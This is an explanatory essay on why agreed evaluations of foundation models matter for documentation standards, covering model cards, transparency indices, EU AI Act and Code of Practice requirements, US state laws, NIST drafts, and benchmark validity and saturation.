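# Shared evaluations of foundation models as a basis for common documentation standards

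## Why model documentation depends on agreed tests

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021, and EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. The company or group that trains and releases the model is its developer, or "provider" in EU law. One foundation model can be used in thousands of products. The people who build those products, and the regulators who oversee them, need to know what the model can do, what harm it could cause and what its developer has done to prevent that harm. Most of them cannot find this out themselves, so they depend on the model report, the document a developer publishes about its model, which may be called a model card, system card or technical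 report.

Model reports get much of their substance from evaluations, which are organised tests of a model. In some, a program gives the model thousands of exam questions and counts the right answers. In others, experts spend days trying to get the model to produce dangerous instructions, or researchers compare how well volunteers do a task with and without the model's help. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which people use to compare models. A well-known example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. An evaluation suite is a set of evaluations chosen to run together because they jointly support a stated claim about a model.

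Documentation norms are shared expectations, voluntary or legal, about what a model report must contain. Few of them are detailed. One explanation is that developers, governments and researchers have never agreed on how to test the models.

### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with sheets listing their operating characteristics. The makers of a dataset would answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses suit it. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended uses and measured performance. It reports performance separately by group, such as by age or sex, so that a good average cannot hide bad results for some people.

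Mitchell and colleagues illustrated model cards with a model that detects smiles in photographs and another that scores online comments for toxicity. Choosing tests for models like these is fairly easy. A smile detector, for example, should detect smiles accurately, and equally well on everyone's face. A foundation model has no single job, so it has no obvious test, and model cards include a section for results but no rule about which results to report.

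Developers responded by writing more. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card covers the model and its safeguards, and usually describes what outside experts got the model to do. Some recent ones run well past a hundred pages. The name has become fairly standard, but the contents still vary.

### The Partnership on AI's argument

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, took up this problem in 2024. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, Howell and Ifayemi compared the coverage of documentation in eight policy frameworks. Two had binding provisions for developers: the EU's AI Act and a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The others were the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the commitments that 16 developers made at the Seoul summit, the risk management framework of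 the US standards agency NIST, the OECD's AI principles, a Council of Europe treaty and a British white paper.

The frameworks covered much of the same subject matter but gave little detail. They commonly called for a record of the model's design, training data, capabilities, testing and suitable uses. The Hiroshima code called for transparency reports with "meaningful information" without explaining the phrase. The NIST framework recommended that developers document their test sets and metrics, but did not recommend any particular ones. Howell and Ifayemi found no serious conflicts between the eight frameworks because the texts were too vague to conflict, but they expected problems once governments began to fill in the details separately.

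Howell and Ifayemi attributed the vagueness to a lack of consensus on the form and content of good documentation. This is partly because people don't agree on how to assess a model's capabilities, its risks or the effectiveness of its mitigations (measures that lower a risk, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons). Rule-writers therefore have no settled methods to specify for the "results" part of a model report. For this reason, they argued that joint research should come early. It could produce shared understanding and agreed evaluations, which could give people a basis for agreeing on documentation. Governments could then write the agreed practice into their frameworks. Howell and Ifayemi even hoped that national testing institutes might one day accept each other's evaluations.

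This chain of effects is plausible, but each step is only a possibility. The evidence comes from a comparison of policy texts and consultations with experts, which can show that documentation norms and agreed tests are both missing, but not that supplying the tests would lead to the norms.

Howell and Ifayemi also say that missing tests explain the disagreement only "in part", and some of the other causes they give have nothing to do with testing. Regulators, product builders and independent researchers want different things from the same document. Publishing some details may expose trade secrets or weaken security. Product builders also need different information for different products. Above all, the people they consulted wanted documentation of training data to be standardised, and no benchmark will settle how a company should describe a dataset of trillions of words.

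### What developers disclose now

The best evidence on current practice comes from a yearly index that researchers at Stanford and other American universities have run since 2023. They score each developer on 100 indicators, giving a point for each specified piece of information the developer discloses, so the index measures openness, not the quality or safety of the model. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). It then fell to 40.69 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), in which IBM scored 95 and Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

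The size of that fall means little. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several of the old ones stricter. The set of companies also changed. All 14 companies wrote their own submissions in 2024, but only 7 of 13 did in 2025, and company-written submissions scored roughly twice as high as those the researchers had to compile themselves. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may have contributed to the drop.

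The decline in disclosure is easier to believe because companies have also stopped publishing specific information that they used to share. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card explained at some length how the company enforced its usage policies, but the card for its later model o3 had very little on the subject.

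A few indicators about evaluation matter more to the question of tests than the overall average does. The table shows how many of the 13 developers earned the point for each one.

| What the developer evaluated | Published results | Published code and prompts for repeating the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 | 1 |
| Effect of mitigations | 3 | 0 |

None of the 13 disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

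The left-hand column could be read as support for the Partnership's argument, since capability benchmarks are plentiful and agreed tests of risk are scarce. But Wan and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas published risks may invite lawsuits. Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) support this explanation. Developers tended to put off disclosures about data sources, labour and similar matters unless a disclosure helped to sell the product or satisfied a regulator. IBM's score also weakens the Partnership's argument. IBM had no better science of evaluation to draw on than anyone else (though its flagship was a fairly small model, which probably made disclosure easier), yet it earned points that its larger rivals did not, so willingness to disclose clearly accounts for a good part of the gap.

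Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. It also found that nobody has the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability over time.

The Partnership on AI has examined a different part of the record, the effects of models after release. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about 13 developers, nine of which the Stanford-led index had also scored. They looked at four practices: sharing data on usage, supporting research into effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They split these into 19 activities for scoring (Smith, 2026, *Report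 on foundation model impacts released*).

The leading companies had made significant progress on usage data and moderate progress on the other three practices. Other companies had made limited progress on reporting incidents. The public now knows more about what people use these models for, but still doesn't know how common serious harms are. Although none of this concerns test results, the lack of agreed methods is a problem here too. Developers report environmental impacts in different ways, and Partnership on AI concludes that standards for this reporting are crucial. Even for a physical quantity like energy use, two companies' figures can be compared only if they use an agreed method of measurement.

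### Choosing, running and reporting

"Standardising evaluations" can mean agreeing on which tests developers run, how they run them, or how they report the results. Agreeing on one of these does not settle the others, though people often talk as if it did.

Suppose two developers, A and B, agree to use the same benchmark of 100 chemistry questions. Their models are equally good, and each has a 40% chance of answering any given question correctly on any given try. Developer A allows one try per question, and its model scores about 40. Developer B allows five tries and counts a question as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so B's model scores about 92. The gap would be smaller in practice, because real questions vary in difficulty and a model that fails once on a hard question will often fail again. But a reader who saw only the benchmark's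 name and the two scores would wrongly conclude that B's model was better.

Suppose A and B also agree on one try per question, and both models score about 40. Developer A publishes that score. Developer B publishes only the score for the 30 questions on organic chemistry, where its model happened to do best. Their model reports still don't match, even though both developers ran the same test in the same way.

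Suppose developers A and B adopt a common form before agreeing on tests. The form has boxes for the benchmark, the number of tries and the score. Both fill it in honestly, but A reports results on chemistry questions and B on virology questions, so their scores cannot be compared even though the forms look identical.

Real developers in the 2025 index fall somewhere in the middle of this example. Twelve published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to see exactly how the tests were run. The index itself illustrates the same problem, because it kept its reporting format (a score out of 100) but changed most of its questions, so little can be concluded from the difference between 58 and 40.

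### The case for starting with the reports

Some of the same evidence supports a rival view that reporting rules can come before agreed tests. Developers would have to state what they tested, how, and with what result in a common format, but they could still choose their own tests.

There is a reasonable case for standardising documentation before tests are agreed. Datasheets and model cards spread without any agreement on tests, and Howell and Ifayemi, who argue for joint research, still want standards bodies to prioritise the form and content of such documents now, building on existing ones. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, an earlier progress report for the Partnership by Tanjaya and Pratt, lists the lack of standardisation and established norms first among the obstacles to sharing information about impacts. It proposes that companies, researchers and civil society define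 the norms together and perhaps turn them into technical standards later. Laws that require developers to document their models are already arriving, before the science has settled. A diversity of tests is also valuable because foundation models go into very different products, and a single official set could limit the field to measuring whatever was easy to measure when the set was chosen.

A small natural experiment supports the rival view that a template alone can make documentation more standardised. In 2025 the index team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for every indicator for the first time. The answers were more uniform than in earlier years, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the examples. IBM's submission copied the examples' formatting almost throughout. However, these were answers to a questionnaire, mostly from companies that had volunteered to fill it in,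 so they don't show whether developers would follow a template as closely in their own model reports.

A template cannot make the contents of disclosures comparable. IBM answered the question about risk evaluation with seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87, for categories such as deception and violence, from a set of harm tests called ATTAQ. Anthropic earned the same point with different tests. Each disclosure helps readers check the company's claims about its own model, but comparing the two doesn't show which model is less likely to deceive its users, even when both companies fill in the same template.

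## Deciding what the tests must support

IBM and Anthropic could earn the same point with different tests because the indicator did not specify the claim that the tests should support. Anyone designing a shared test suite faces the same problem. It works better to list the statements that a model report has to make and identify who will rely on each one before looking for benchmarks or other evidence. Some statements need no test, and a few need evidence that tests cannot provide.

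### Statements, readers and evidence

A company that builds a tutoring app wants to know how well the model explains algebra, in which languages it performs worse, and which version the company is paying for. A regulator worries more about whether the model could contribute to a disaster, and whether the safeguards built into or around it would stop someone determined to misuse it. Independent researchers want enough detail to check what the developer told the company and the regulator.

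| Statement in the model report | Who mainly relies on it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This report describes version X | Everyone | A version record, no test |
| The training data came from these sources | Researchers, regulators, rights holders | Company records, no test |
| The model does this task at this level | Product builders | Scores on similar tasks, with the test settings |
| It does badly in these circumstances | Product builders, the people affected | Tests across languages, groups and unusual inputs |
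| Its safeguards hold against this kind of attacker | Regulators, product builders | Attacks by skilled testers with stated time and resources |
| It does not add seriously to this danger | Regulators, the public | Several kinds of test, plus a decision about how much danger is acceptable |

Claims that a model can do something are much easier to support than claims that it can't. One clean success proves that a model can solve a problem, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or left out a useful tool.

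Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a forbidden answer out of a model, and all fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that such attempts work less than 1% of the time. When every attempt fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Across a million attempts by real users, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 successes. The limit applies only to the kinds of attempt the testers thought of.

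This matters because the newer laws are mostly interested in the last two rows of the table.

### What current rules require

The EU AI Act has the most detailed list. Article 53 normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that covers its testing process and evaluation results. The developer must give this to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents. For most models, it covers facts such as architecture, training data and energy consumption. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also describe their evaluation strategies in detail, with results, criteria, metrics and a method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe adversarial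 testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from Article 53's documentation duties unless they have systemic risk.

Annex XI lets developers use available public test protocols or "other evaluation methodologies", which in practice allows any method. Article 55 sounds stricter because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out that there were no standards to promote the quality of these evaluations, even though the EU was the only jurisdiction that made them compulsory. The law therefore relied on standards that had yet to be developed, and that the Partnership on AI wanted people to create.

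Product builders get less documentation. Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists what a developer must give to companies that build on its model. The list does not include evaluation results, although Article 53 says the documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. So the readers who most need capability scores have no explicit right to them. The public has no right to either set of documents.

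The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply, though they may also do so in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which gives developers one place to record the facts that the annexes require. The law firm Sidley calls the form user-friendly.

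The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and goes much further. The developer must send the AI Office a safety model report that describes the model, documents how the developer assessed and reduced each serious risk, and justifies the decision to release the model. The developer publishes a summary only where that would help people assess or reduce the risks. Every report must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

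In Appendix 3 of the chapter, the Code requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the earlier example of 100 chemistry questions, the test lacks internal validity if the answer key contains mistakes or the questions were in the model's training data, because the score is then wrong even as a measure of those 100 questions. It lacks external validity if the score is right but is a poor guide to how the model would help someone in a laboratory. The result is not reproducible if an outsider using the same questions, prompts and settings gets a different score.

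These requirements are good but leave a lot to interpretation. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) proposes practices for meeting them when designing, implementing, executing and documenting an evaluation. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes the same three requirements, along with "appropriate safety margins", in a template for developers' own safety policies.

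Appendix 3 also regulates elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to bring out a model's best performance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), these efforts must match what a malicious user could manage, and may involve extra computing time, better tools or further training of the model. Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes exemptions for a developer that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts and for a model comparably safe to one that has already passed.

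The second exemption gives benchmarks some legal weight. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison with the earlier model depends partly on similar benchmark performance. A benchmark score can therefore help to excuse a developer from outside testing, although the rules do not specify which benchmarks count.

All of this became enforceable on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Chinese news outlet Yicai reported that product builders can now complain to the Commission if they think a developer's technical documentation falls short (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*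 (Mätzler). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Most of the EU's paperwork, by contrast, is not public. The law also requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry consensus. If a consensus suite of evaluations appeared, developers would have to account for it without any change to the law.

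New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced most of the text with wording modelled on California's law. Both state laws could still face a federal challenge, since in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

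The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire run by the OECD, open since February 2025. While the OECD was still designing it, Howell and Ifayemi urged the G7 to add detail on the relevant risks and on the form and content of documentation. The final questionnaire consists of fairly open questions about a company's practices, including how it identifies risks and tests models before release. Companies answer for the whole organisation, so a reader may learn that a company does adversarial testing without learning how any particular model performed.

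| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Required statement about evaluation | Names a specific test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI, general-purpose models (open-source ones exempt unless they have systemic risk) | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | Testing process and evaluation results, for regulators on request | No |
| AI Act, Annex XI, systemic-risk models | Same | Evaluation strategies, criteria, metrics, results and limitations; adversarial testing where applicable | No |
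| AI Act, Annex XII (same open-source exemption) | Same | Information on capabilities and limitations for product builders; results not listed | No |
| EU Code, documentation form | Voluntary way to comply | Facts about the model that the annexes require | No |
| EU Code, safety model report and Appendix 3 | Voluntary way to comply | Risk assessments, results, mitigations and reasons for release | No, but sets quality requirements |
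| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, results and outside involvement | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Much the same as California | No |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Voluntary | Company-wide description of risk evaluation and testing | No |

The right-hand column is the most important because a developer could meet every rule in the table and still produce results that nobody can compare with another developer's.

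### Standards in progress

Formal standards are the obvious place for the missing detail. The US agency NIST is writing a "zero draft" on documenting datasets and models, a nearly complete text that a standards body can use as its starting point. The outline it published first, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), did not settle what the templates should record about tests. NIST asked reviewers how to work "TEVV" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) into the templates, and the evaluation section for models ended with a row that read "Other TEVV fields?". The agency wanted fields general enough for almost any setting, but also suggestions for commonly used test information.

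The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026. It filled the gap by adding boxes for evaluation methodology, third-party evaluation (testing by someone independent of the developer) and the reliability of the results, which can include confidence intervals. Another box covers performance "particularly on established benchmarks", but the draft doesn't specify which ones.

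The current draft also lets developers leave most fields empty. In the basic template for models, a developer only has to fill in the field that identifies the model, and evaluation is optional. A more demanding "default profile" raises evaluation to "recommended", but a developer can skip a recommended field and still claim to conform, so a document with no test results could meet the standard. The 2025 outline had recommended that developers provide every field in the template.

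The default profile's treatment of risk is even weaker. It recommends a risk analysis if someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to this model or a similar one. That may be reasonable for a photo classifier, but it makes little sense for rare catastrophes, which people need to analyze before they happen.

The draft covers only a model's architecture and parameters, so it also leaves out safeguards around the model, such as a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers. Amironesei and Dunietz say that NIST found no principled way to include some surrounding components and exclude others, and that too little has been written about documenting whole systems. This is an honest reason, but the public uses the whole system. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked for clearer system-level guidance in its response to the outline, according to CADE's *The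 Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

Comments closed on 16 September 2026. NIST plans to pass the finished text to the US committee that takes part in SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. If SC 42 accepts the project, NIST will be one of many contributors, and the eventual standard will be voluntary.

A companion draft on testing won't name tests either. NIST describes it as a general framework that "will not focus on specific TEVV methods". This caution is understandable because NIST's draft guidance on running benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

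SC 42's other relevant work includes ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation; ISO/IEC 12792, which provides a common vocabulary for transparency; and the 42119 series, which covers testing of AI systems. These help people organise and describe testing, but they do not set questions that all developers must put to their models.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes standards to support the AI Act. These standards are voluntary, but a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the law. Most of JTC 21's current work concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and the EU has postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also provides for standards on general-purpose models. Until they exist, developers can rely on the Code.

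### One claim, taken apart

A developer might write in a safety model report, "This model gives novices no significant help with a biological weapon." This sentence contains at least eight questions, though it reads as a single finding.

| Part of the claim | What someone has to find out | Suitable evidence | Can a benchmark settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This model" | Which version, with which safeguards, and can users remove them? | Version and release records | No |
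| "Novices" | How much training, time, money and support do they have? | A written definition | No, this is a choice |
| Knowledge | Does the model know more than a novice could easily find out? | Exam-style questions, with scores from people for comparison | Largely |
| Access | Will the released product share that knowledge with the wrong person? | Attacks by skilled testers | Partly; a fixed set contains only known attacks |
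| "Help" | Do people do better with the model than with other sources? | An uplift study, which compares people with and without the model on harmless tasks | No |
| "A biological weapon" | Does success on harmless tasks predict success at the real thing? | Expert judgement | No, and no ethical experiment could |
| "Significant" | How large an increase would matter? | A threshold and the reasons for it | No, this is a choice |
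| Time | Will the claim still be true in six months? | Monitoring and repeated tests | No, though a new run can give a warning |

Benchmarks do well on only one row, but it is a useful one. A model that knows less than a novice could find with a search engine is unlikely to be much help, so a cheap knowledge test can show when the expensive studies are unnecessary, provided the testers tried hard to get good answers. A high score is harder to interpret, because it removes that reassurance without showing that the model can guide a beginner through practical work.

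"Significant" causes particular trouble because it can mean either statistically significant or large enough to matter. If 5 of 50 people succeed at a harmless task without the model and 7 of 50 succeed with it, the difference of 4 percentage points is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +17 points, so the study is compatible with the model more than doubling the success rate. A developer could truthfully write "no significant difference" after a study too small to detect one. The report should give the largest increase that the study cannot rule out, and the threshold should be set before anyone sees the results.

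Even a perfect measurement of how much a model helps attackers would miss part of the danger, because no test of the model can measure how many people will attempt an attack. Suppose ten people would try without the model, each with a 1% chance of success, for an expected 0.1 successful attacks. If the model doubles each person's chance to 2%, the expected number rises to 0.2. If the model's existence also encourages ten more people to try, it rises to 0.4.

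The laws also set different thresholds. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon, and incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer that follows the EU Code defines its own levels of unacceptable risk and has to justify them. The same test results could therefore support a conclusion of "below the threshold" in one document but not in the other.

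Agreement on method may come before agreement on thresholds. In November 2026 the US government released a draft on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

### Naming tests in law

Lawmakers could write a fixed suite of tests into the rules, or they could keep the approach in the table of rules and require rigorous tests that the developer chooses.

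A fixed suite would make results comparable and stop developers from publishing only their best scores. In the earlier example, developer B could no longer report only its organic chemistry results. Small companies would save the cost of designing their own tests. A fixed suite would also be fairer in one respect, because a company that faces a fine of 3% of its turnover ought to know what it has to do, and lawyers can argue for years about what "state of the art" means.

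Tests go out of date faster than laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Drafters looking for a capability test in 2023 would very likely have picked MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had already scored 86% on it that March, and the leading models soon clustered around 90%, too close together for the test to separate them, a problem researchers call saturation. A law that named MMLU would still require developers to report those scores today.

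When a test is compulsory, companies also learn to design their products for it. European law once fixed a laboratory driving cycle for measuring cars' fuel consumption, and manufacturers designed cars to do well on it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that real-world carbon dioxide emissions were about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and about 42% above them in 2015. The EU eventually replaced the test. The problem could be worse with AI models, because a developer can train directly on questions that resemble the official ones. But the growing gap in car emissions would have been much harder to spot if each manufacturer had chosen its own driving cycle instead of using the same official test.

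NIST seems to share the concern that one suite can't work for every product. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), starts from the observation that evaluation methods vary widely between applications. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the framework as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". This is good advice for a hospital choosing a product, but less helpful to a regulator with ten safety model reports on the same four dangers.

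Letting developers choose their own tests also requires someone else to judge whether those tests were rigorous. The EU has given this job to outside evaluators and the AI Office, which can now test models itself. The European Commission has also sought contractors to help, with one part of the tender for evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. It is still unclear whether the AI Office has enough expertise to overrule a leading developer on a technical question.

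Nobody has good evidence about which approach produces better documentation. In a NIST report, Julia Lane found that standards bodies often develop AI standards without a formal way to measure whether people adopt them or whether they work, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*.

The worked example suggests that the answer should depend on the claim. A common test is realistic for the knowledge row, and a common set of known attacks would be a sensible minimum for the access row. For "help", the rules can specify a method and a minimum study size, but not a list of questions. The thresholds need a political decision, and using a benchmark would only hide that. The statute should probably contain the required statements and quality requirements, and leave the names of tests to a separate document that experts can revise every year.

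Existing rules allow for such a document. The AI Act refers to standardised protocols, and SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use standards and industry consensus. NIST's draft allows anyone to write a "profile" that adds fields and requirements to the basic template for a particular setting, so a profile for the most capable models could make a core set of results compulsory. Paskov and colleagues proposed an EU taskforce to set standards for evaluations, and such a body could maintain the list.

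The main objection to a common core is that it will sink to the lowest common denominator, as Howell and Ifayemi warned in 2024. Their worry has since proved justified. Between NIST's outline and its full draft, evaluation went from a recommended field to an optional one in the basic template. New York started with a duty to keep repeatable test records and ended with a law much like California's. Standards bodies work by consensus, so they tend to make a requirement optional when enough members dislike it.

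But a low minimum still improves on what developers below it do now. In the 2025 transparency index, only 4 of 13 developers published results from risk evaluations, so even a modest compulsory core would have required the other nine to disclose something new. The greater danger is that the four would cut back to the minimum once it became official. Rules can discourage this by treating the core as only part of the evidence. A developer would run the common tests, add its own for the risks they miss, and explain why the combined results support its claim. NIST's profiles already apply a similar rule, since they can make an optional field compulsory but not the reverse.

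## Measuring capabilities

A common core of tests is easiest to build for capabilities, because developers already publish capability results and researchers have written far more benchmarks than any suite could use. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 model reports and similar documents that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Anyone building a shared suite will therefore spend most of their time rejecting tests.

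### Defining the ability and covering it

A test's construct is the ability, tendency or risk that testers want to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures its construct. The terms come from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to study traits they can't observe directly, such as extraversion. Testers can't observe a model's mathematical reasoning directly either, so they set problems and infer the ability from the answers.

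A model's score on GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems, depends on more than its reasoning. The model has to understand the text, work out the steps and do the arithmetic, so one that reasons well but multiplies badly will lose points. GSM8K's developers gave their own model a calculator for this reason, but others running the test may not. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) suggests changing the test itself so that a model can answer with an expression such as 12 × 37 and the scoring program works it out. The paper judges GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but has reservations about using its scores to support claims about logical reasoning.

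Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers deal with problems like this. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers, excluded some, and answered 21 questions about each of the remaining 445.

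| What the benchmark's paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even the result in the first row is weaker than it looks, because 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Two benchmarks with the same word in their titles may therefore measure different things.

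These percentages are approximate, although they are given with decimals. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covered only conference papers, so it missed benchmarks that companies release on their own. It recorded only what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers didn't discuss validity, although a regulator would then have to take that on trust. These limitations can't easily explain the very low figure for statistics, however. That figure matters for documentation because a model report usually presents scores the same way the benchmark does.

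Once the suite's designers have a definition, they have to check that the questions cover it. In the review, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on whatever questions were easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that people can work with on paper, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

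The mix of questions can matter as much as the questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of organic chemistry questions right and 40% of all other chemistry questions. It scores 80 on a 100-question test with 80 organic questions, but 65 on one with 50. Neither test is wrong, but the designers should decide on the mix before they see any model's results, and publish the scores for each part along with the total. They should also check that the model isn't losing points for irrelevant reasons. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a specific output format, which is itself difficult for some models, so testers can try the format separately on very easy questions.

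### Choosing the right difficulty

A test separates two models only if it contains questions that one can answer and the other can't. MMLU had many such questions in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. Scores later stopped rising around 90%, which Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, attributes to errors in the test. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

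Its successors don't stay difficult for long either. Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of academic questions, appeared in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the top score was 44.7%. In November Anthropic announced a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though the model had access to tools.

Akhtar and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to measure saturation. They define a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score. If the top scores are close together but low, the benchmark has stagnated, and the scores of better models may spread out again. The definition does not include human performance, because models can surpass the human level and still differ from one another.

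The saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance with a different sample of questions. If *R* is the gap divided by its standard error, the index is exp(−*R*²). It equals 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error.

Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. With all 10,000 questions counted, the standard error of the gap is about 0.44 percentage points, so *R* is about 4.5 and the index is practically zero, which means the models clearly differ. Akhtar and colleagues instead use the square root of the test's size, in this case 100, because some benchmarks in their sample have hundreds of thousands of items, which would have made almost any gap look large. The standard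 error then becomes 4.4 points, *R* falls to 0.45 and the index rises to 0.82, which they class as high saturation.

Of the 60 text benchmarks analysed, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more. Rerunning the analysis with the full test sizes instead of their square roots hardly changed the ranking of the benchmarks (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking is therefore fairly solid, but the headline result that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on the use of the square root.

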